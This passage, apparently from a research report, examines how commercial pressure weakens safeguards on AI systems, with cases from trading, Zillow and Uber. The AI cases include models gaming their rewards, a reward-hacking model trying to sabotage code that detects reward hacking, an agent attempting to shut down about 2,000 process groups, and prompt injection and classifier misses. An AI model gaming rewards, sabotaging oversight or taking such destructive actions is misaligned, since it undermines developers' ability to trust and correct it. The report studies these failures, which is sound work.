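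If this holds for large commercial models, developers with bigger budgets have more reason to optimize hard, even without a competitor. Whether it does is very uncertain, since a chess puzzle has one correct answer and leaves little room for reward hacking. In the chess results, the extra training kept raising the chance that a model's single answer was right, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right, and sometimes lowered it.

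On hard puzzles, the trained model often played some correct moves that the earlier model had almost never played, but the training also reinforced some wrong moves. A rare gamed answer could become common in the same way if the model tries it at least once during training.

The likelihood of this depends on how many attempts the model makes at each problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues also find that the best number of attempts rises with the computing budget before leveling off, in one case at around 512. On hard problems, the model needs many attempts to find rare successes. But if each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a trick that fools the checker, the trick turns up less than 1% of the time with eight attempts and about 40% of the time with 512. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's worry about wider searches.

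### When the reward has a loophole

Batra and colleagues ran into reward hacking while developing their model. To encourage it to look at the right objects, they gave it extra reward for drawing boxes around them. The scoring program paired each true box with the model's best match, so drawing more boxes gave the model more chances at a good score. The model began filling its answers with boxes for objects that weren't there, and its accuracy on validation questions fell from 74.9% to 23.7%.

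Batra and colleagues first added a penalty for listing too many or too few objects, which brought accuracy back to 61.7%. They then rewarded only boxes around objects relevant to the question, and only when the final answer was correct, which raised accuracy to 76.3%. This took a good deal of work and left the model only 1.4 points more accurate than the one trained without the extra reward, although better training data later raised accuracy to 87.9%.

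They noticed the problem because they could compare the reward with correct answers to the questions. A developer who had only the reward would have seen a rising score. A small KL penalty probably wouldn't have helped much. With the β of 0.01 in their standard recipe, the formula above implies that even a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a gamed answer by about 22,000.

In Batra and colleagues' case, the gaming harmed the task the developers were working on, but gaming may also harm a model's behavior elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave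 in other situations, for example by trying to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, though the model kept cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks, so their experiment shows that the harm can spread but provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

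Such spillovers give developers a selfish reason to repair their tests, besides complaints from programmers whose code doesn't work. A model that sabotages code endangers the company that trained it, because that company probably uses it to write software. The easy fix weakens this incentive somewhat, since a developer could prevent the wider harm without closing the loophole.

### Why developers loosened the penalty

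The published reasons are technical. Developers who dropped the penalty wanted higher scores, longer reasoning or more exploration, and those who kept it wanted stable training or better results on other tasks. Cost may also be a factor, because a KL penalty requires the developer to run a second model, the reference, alongside the one in training. Zhang and colleagues describe a recipe called GPG that needs no reference model and say that this makes large training runs easier to scale.

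Developers who kept the penalty and those who dropped it mostly judged it by the finished model's scores. Batra and colleagues kept the penalty because their scores were higher with it. Cheng and colleagues kept it for easy problems and removed it for hard ones, also because scores were higher that way. These comparisons don't measure how often the models with and without the penalty gamed their rewards, so developers can't use them to tell how much gaming the penalty prevents.

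The evidence partly supports comparing a KL penalty to the precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where every precaution lowers a team's score. Hong and colleagues' early results are consistent with that comparison, but Batra and colleagues found that the penalty raised their model's score.

Whether competition caused the loosening is a matter of inference. The teams did compare themselves with rivals. The first figure in *DAPO* shows its model overtaking DeepSeek's, and *DAPO* describes its results as "industry-level." But university researchers, who have no customers to lose, also try to beat published scores. A developer with no competitors might also have removed the penalty if it slowed learning. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether firms regularized less than they thought wise because a rival was ahead, which technical reports don't discuss.

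The published recipes are also an unusual sample, because most come from developers who release their models openly, and they concern math and programming, where a program can check the answers. The ByteDance team wrote their report partly because OpenAI and DeepSeek had withheld important details of their training. Companies that sell access to closed models publish little about their penalties, so outsiders cannot tell whether they regularize more or less than the open developers do.

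Developers have some reason to regularize more when they train on user ratings, which are easier to game than a whole-number answer to a math problem. The ByteDance team described staying close to the original model as part of the goal when training on human feedback, and dropped the penalty for drifting from it only for reasoning. A closed developer could follow the same recipe for math and keep a strong penalty when training the model to chat, or it could drop the penalty in both cases. Its customers could judge which it had done only from the model's behavior.

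## Usage records, field studies and surveys of supervision at work

Companies publish little about how hard they train their models, but it is easier to find out how closely people supervise those models. A coding agent can log the commands it ran, which ones a person approved and how long it worked before someone stepped in. Anthropic has published several summaries of such logs, and outside researchers have studied what happened to output and review when developers started using AI.

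### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models through its public API and in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an anonymous summary of the study.

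Experience may not be the cause. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. Others may have stopped using it after a bad experience, so they would count only among the new users. The prompts were also originally on by default, and some new users probably clicked through them until they found out how to turn them off.

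Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Some of the increase is a switch from one kind of human check to another, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad command and can only stop the agent while it works. Interrupting is the weaker check, since the user has to be watching and the command may already have run. The logs don't record whether users were paying attention between interruptions, so they can't show whether experienced users supervise less overall.

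Users also let the agent work longer without input, but only in rare cases. A turn is the work the agent does between user messages. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. A passage of the study that Ftrain reposted puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes, so the longest turns may have become slightly shorter after early January.

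Anthropic contrasts these times with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It acknowledges that the two times measure different things, since METR's figure is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. An agent that fails on half of its five-hour tasks needs someone to check its work, so users may have good reason to limit its autonomy.

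A long turn doesn't always mean that an agent is doing a lot of unsupervised work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code logs from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over when the user steps in, so its longest turns will almost always show little supervision. In a small sample that its researchers examined, one agent had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

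A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a language model to attribute each decision in the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions. Users who seemed to know the subject well got about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

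This suggests that many people now supervise the goal and the result instead of each step. That is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is building the wrong thing, but it is poorly suited to stopping one that is about to delete the wrong folder. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, where supervision is probably weakest. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

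### Claude Code's new default

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that it no longer asks the user to approve each action, starting with new sessions on individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, a classifier that automatically sorts each action as acceptable or risky before the agent takes it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

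Users can still choose manual approval, and those who had already set a default kept it unless they agreed to switch. Enterprise plan customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's main argument is that asking users for permission no longer provided much of a check. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with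 permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands, which suggests that they paid more attention to more interesting questions.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's totals imply the following split:

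| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of six. If that pattern holds in real use, people are a weak backup for the classifier, because the commands it misses are also hard for people to recognize.

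The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the $2 check in the payment example would prevent only $1.36 of expected loss.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they had no files of their own to lose and some may have realized that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were low throughout. However, testers who saw more prompts may also have differed from the others.

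The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic's article doesn't give a false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. One customer, the software company Gusto, found that the classifier blocked something in roughly 10% of its sessions, but this doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated how much harm the agent had done and judged whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

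These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. If the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions in every 10,000 contain serious harm. Serious harm is less common among flagged auto mode sessions than among flagged manual ones, but it is more common across all auto mode sessions if the systems flag them more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't give the two flagging rates.

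Users also chose their own mode. Those who turned on auto mode may have been more skilled, or they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look more dangerous than they are. An experiment that randomly assigned users to a mode would avoid both problems.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. About 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated reviewer, although OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

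The test provides little evidence about the classifier. With permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. But Anthropic used the results to advertise against a competitor, which shows that it thinks customers care about this kind of safety.

Outside researchers have found failures too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be lower.

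The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that people stop reading approval prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he points out that auto mode's classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second program before running the tests. The second program steals the user's data. He doesn't see how auto mode could prevent this, because fetching a program before running tests is normal. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

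Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change. It says auto mode makes models built for long tasks "more practical to leave running for hours." It also reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted the feature ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging. Heavy users of coding agents probably produce more pull requests anyway and are more likely to try a new feature, so some of this difference may have existed before they turned on auto mode.

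Still, Anthropic bears some of the risk, because its own staff use auto mode by default. In one session at the company, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete others. The classifier blocked the commands, which would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic's reliance on the classifier to protect its own training runs suggests that the company has some confidence in it.

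### Can removing a human check make an agent safer?

Replacing human approval with an automated check can reduce the number of dangerous commands that get through, if the approval has become a formality and the replacement is better. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many before more got through than under human approval. A 25% increase in pull requests is far too small to cause that, if the number of dangerous commands grows at a similar rate and the classifier performs as well in real work as in the test.

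The effect on a user depends on what they did before. Someone who had switched off all permission checks gains a check, and someone who approved everything by habit loses very little. But a careful programmer who read each command may have caught more than the classifier does, and could stop reading under the new default. Data on the average user can't show how many people belong to each group.

An attacker who finds a command that a widely used classifier wrongly allows can use it against everyone who runs the same version. Programmers who review their own agents make different mistakes, so a command that gets past one of them may not get past the others. Catalini and colleagues raise a related concern about AI checkers that make the same errors as the agents they check.

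Longer runs may also encourage people to give agents more valuable work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Engineers at Nuro, a customer in the article that develops self-driving technology, leave agents running overnight to improve the scores Nuro uses to evaluate its driving software. The agents examine failures, run experiments and keep whatever raises the score. One agent that staff engineer Kai Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

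Nuro's agents search for a higher score overnight with little supervision, and people review their pull requests in the morning. This doesn't mean that the agents game the evaluation, but the review has to catch any loophole they find. Reading the code may not be enough, because a change that exploits a flaw in the evaluation can look like an ordinary improvement.

Nuro's case also shows that a firm can want partial autonomy. Its engineers disliked approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute that automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

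Several of the people Vorwerck interviewed kept human checks for particular kinds of work. Zhou reviews the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, weighing the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be." These examples fit the prediction that people keep a check where a mistake would seriously harm them. However, Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, and companies that let agents do everything would have been less reassuring examples.

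### More code than people can review

Firms gain less from an agent that writes code quickly if its work has to wait for a person to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit how much AI its developers could use.

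It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. On average, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The researchers' preferred estimate is a 46% gain for a developer who used AI as much as was typical in April 2026. They are more confident that output rose than they are in the size of the gain, because developers decided for themselves when and how much to use AI.

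A public target gives people a reason to game the measure, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure how useful the additional code was.

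The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages hide an increase in the total amount of human review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, they imply roughly these numbers:

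| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went without any human review rose about ninefold. Much of the additional human review was superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without writing anything roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The technology chief's chosen measure showed the faster output but not how review had changed.

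Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security flaws, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The results are also consistent with weaker review causing harm that takes longer to appear.

This case supports the idea that output pressure reduces human checks, but the process was less deliberate than in some models. The company made code easier to write, and then its reviewers couldn't keep up. It could have accepted a longer queue, hired reviewers or automated the review, and it mostly automated. He and colleagues don't report whether competitors influenced the target. They also regard the company as an unusually favorable case, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

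Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose by about 70%. The cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19, which is still small compared with an engineer's pay.

### Why more code brings few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

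Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple version of their model with equal weights, doubling the supply of code while human effort stays the same raises final output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

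A firm in this position gains little from making its agents write faster, so it has a strong reason to speed up the human steps. It could train more reviewers or give them better tools, but it could also ask them to read less. The incentive to remove human checks may therefore grow as AI gets better at everything else. Training the agents harder could help indirectly, if more reliable code takes less time to review.

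However, shipping more software may not bring in more customers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether people hadn't discovered them yet. A firm that weakened its reviews to release more apps that few people used would take on more risk for very little revenue. The marketplace data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

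### What firms and workers report in surveys

Most firms are still at an earlier stage than the company in He and colleagues' study. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

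Even these figures overstate how common agents are within a firm, because a firm counts if it has scaled them in a single department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade press article about the survey, only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the most common area, and 10% in software engineering. The figures also don't show how much these agents may do without approval. A firm that gives one agent access to its bank account may have delegated more than a firm with thousands of agents that draft replies for employees to check.

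McKinsey's survey provides some evidence that firms don't profit most by removing people. About 6% of respondents said AI had brought their organization significant value and at least 5% of its earnings. These organizations were more likely than others to have rules for when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most departments. Good checks may have helped them succeed, or successful companies may be better organized. Only 92 respondents were in this group, and they estimated the benefits themselves.

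Labor savings have also been smaller than expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. This suggests that few firms have yet cut staff on a large scale, though they may have saved labor by slowing hiring or giving reviewers more work. Another 39% expect reductions in the coming year.

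One in five respondents said their organization had limited its use of AI because of running costs, such as charges for the text that models process. These limits slow the spread of agents but have a mixed effect on supervision, because a firm that wants to save on computing might cut the AI reviewer before it cuts the agent.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) has more direct evidence of limits on autonomy. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system.

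Accuracy and security were the respondents' main concerns. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the later survey, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%. The need for reliability may be becoming a weaker restraint as the tools improve. The later survey was also a short poll separate from the site's annual one, so it may have drawn people who were less worried.

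Stack Overflow's respondents report much tighter control over agents than appears in the Claude Code logs. Anthropic found that 62% of its users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Some of the difference comes from the products, since more of Stack Overflow's respondents used GitHub Copilot than Claude Code. The questions also differ, since someone who turned off the prompts once may still rarely use autopilot. A programmer who approves nearly every prompt without reading it could also truthfully report that the agent never makes an unapproved change.

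## Case histories from trading, home buying, driverless cars and customer service

Firms have let computers trade shares, price houses, drive cars and answer customers for years, so there are records of what happened after they relaxed their checks. Regulators, courts and accident investigators sometimes also find out why a firm removed a check, because they can read internal documents and question staff. Usage logs seldom show the reason, though they do show how closely people supervise AI systems.

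### Trading firms that skipped checks to save time

A trading firm can have its computer compare every order with preset limits before sending it to an exchange. A limit on order size, for example, stops a faulty program from buying a million shares instead of a thousand. Each check delays the order slightly, and a rival may get the trade in the meantime.

*How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) reports interviews with nine firms that trade with their own money. Every firm limited the size of its orders and positions, but only about half checked that an order's price fell within a set range. No firm applied all its checks to every strategy, and most ran fewer checks on some strategies to reduce delay.

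Speed is valuable because traders race each other. When news raises the value of a share, fast traders try to buy it at the old price before the firm offering it can cancel the offer. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using exchange messages, which also record failed attempts. For the large British companies in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race per minute in each stock. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so a trader whose system spends ten millionths of a second on a check could easily lose.

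The average race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), according to *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research. But there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

Suppose a firm wins 10,000 races a day and earns $10 from each. If the delay from an extra risk check made it lose half of them, the check would cost $50,000 a day. If the check also prevented a $10 million accident once every 1,000 trading days, it would save $10,000 a day on average, so the firm would earn $40,000 a day more without it. These numbers are invented, and Aquilina and colleagues measured the value of speed but did not study risk checks. The example shows how delay can account for almost the entire cost of an automated check.

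If the exchange ran the same check on everyone's orders, nobody would fall behind by being careful. Some of the firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed wanted exchanges to do this to "level the playing field." This fits the race models, in which firms will accept a precaution if their rivals have to take it too. Other firms opposed guidance from regulators, arguing that traders understand the risks better.

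Accidents made some of the firms more careful. Six of the nine firms had experienced a runaway trading program or been caught up in another firm's. One of them now pauses for five to ten seconds when its orders are filled suspiciously fast, about a million times as long as a typical race. Another added checks after one of its programs ran out of control, but a programmer fixing the original error introduced a bug that caused a second runaway.

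One firm makes the head of each trading desk personally liable for losses from breaking risk limits, and has charged one desk head for an entire loss. Desk heads also get no share of any profit made by breaking a limit. These rules give a supervisor a strong reason to pay attention, which the reviewers in Athey and colleagues' model lacked when the AI had the final say. At another firm, the traders who made the most money received higher risk limits.

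The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which draws on more than 30 interviews from the same project, describes similar pressure on brokers. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order. Others ran no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's checks, which did not always stop bad orders. Each company could save time by assuming that another would catch bad orders.

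### A rule against unchecked orders

Before 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The SEC acknowledged that direct access reduced delays and trading costs, but worried that a broker might not know what its customers were doing.

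It gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders per second for two minutes. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 a share, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million before anyone notices. Nobody can read orders at that speed, so a human approval step would be useless. The rule instead requires brokers to run automated checks before each order reaches the exchange, and requires their chief executives to certify every year that the controls comply.

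The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers about $113 million a year, an average of $82,000 each. Several companies thought this was far too low, and one estimated that the technology alone would cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC accepted that the cost might drive some small brokers out of business. It also expected the rule to make competition fairer, because no broker could gain speed by skipping the checks. Nearly all commenters supported the proposal's general aim.

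The ban seems to have ended naked access, the most extreme practice. *Market Access*, a guidance page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes it as effectively prohibited. But brokers still had to design good checks, and one large broker failed to do so.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, it updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

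Knight ran the software on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old function, so some of the orders sent to the eighth server activated it. The old function could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, because Knight had moved the code that counted them in 2005 without retesting the function.

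When the market opened on August 1, the server began sending orders and didn't stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Staff could see a large position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

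Several simple checks could have prevented this or reduced the damage. Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop trading. At the average rate that morning, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second.

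The missing review is hard to explain as a sensible way to save money. Suppose a second technician costs $1,000 and catches 80% of installation errors. If an error costs Knight $460 million, the review pays for itself if the chance of such an error exceeds about 1 in 370,000. Knight bore most of the loss, so it had plenty of reason to pay for the review. The SEC found that Knight's assessments had not considered what would happen if this software malfunctioned.

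The clearest commercial pressure on Knight was a deadline. Knight changed its software so that its customers could join a new New York Stock Exchange program, which the SEC approved on July 3 and which began on August 1. Knight might have lost some customers to a rival if it had missed the first day, but the SEC's order doesn't show that the deadline caused the poor installation, nor does it say that Knight left out the checks to trade faster. The case is therefore weak evidence that competition led Knight to leave out the checks, though it is good evidence that a missing check can be expensive.

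Three of Knight's customers, the online brokers TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, quickly stopped sending it orders for a time, the Chicago Fed reports. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the company from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco. The $12 million settlement was far smaller than the trading loss, but the SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

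That requirement may have mattered more than the fine, because Knight had not learned much from an earlier loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss was enough to make Knight fix that problem, but not enough to make it check whether other systems could also send bad orders.

The market access rule, which required Knight to check its orders, had been in force for more than eight months when Knight's software failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company's controls satisfied the rule, mostly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. The SEC did not enforce the rule against Knight until after the loss.

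### Zillow's race to buy houses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them quickly. Its service, Zillow Offers, used a pricing model to help decide how much to offer. Two competitors, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started earlier. In February 2019, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that "we're racing to scale" and predicted that only a few companies would survive.

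Barton's remarks appear in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who accuse Zillow of misleading them. According to the complaint, human pricing experts originally adjusted the model's estimate before Zillow made an initial offer. In February 2021, Zillow began using its published online estimate as the initial offer for qualifying houses in some markets. The company still inspected a house before making a final offer, so the model didn't have complete control.

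People's changes to the model's prices seem to have mattered more. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024) summarizes investors' allegations about a program called Project Ketchup. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and wanted to buy houses faster, so its purchasing managers raised the model's prices by as much as 7%, and the number of houses it bought more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand explained the growth.

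A judge allowed most of the investors' claims to proceed (Shearman, *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*), but the investors still have to prove them. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

If the allegations are correct, people overrode the model to pay more because the company wanted to buy more houses, not because they had failed to restrain an overconfident model. The number of houses bought was a proxy for building a profitable business, and raising prices was an easy way to increase that number. Having a person approve each price gives little protection if the company judges that person by how many houses they buy.

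Zillow had little room for error. The complaint cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zillow aimed to make no more than 2% on reselling a house, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 house. If the model's price was right, paying 7% more would cost $28,000 and turn that profit into a $20,000 loss, before counting Zillow's fees.

In early 2021, a Zillow executive said that when sellers rejected the company's offers, their houses sold for within 1% of what Zillow had offered. This comparison left out the houses that Zillow bought. Sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the accepted offers could be much less accurate than the rejected ones.

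The investors also allege that Zillow cut the rates it paid contractors, many of whom then did less work for it or refused new jobs. Houses waited longer for renovation, so Zillow had to pay to keep them for longer and was more exposed to a fall in prices. Zillow also took longer to find out how much money it had lost on each house.

Zillow stopped making new purchases in October 2021, and on November 2 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off 25% of its workforce. It had overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses and expected to write down their value by as much as $569 million, or about $32,000 per house. Zillow blamed its inability to predict prices accurately, along with problems in planning renovations. Its explanation and the investors' could both be partly right, because a bad forecast and a deliberate price increase could both have contributed to the overpayment.

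Zillow stopped overpaying for houses without a regulator having to step in, because most of the overpayment came out of its own funds and the loss became obvious once the houses were worth less than it had paid. But it stopped only after thousands of bad purchases, and it did so by leaving the business instead of restoring better checks.

### Uber's missing second operator

Uber tested driverless cars on public roads with employees inside who could take control. In late 2017, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. In March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

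The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary braking. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber turned this off whenever its own software was driving.

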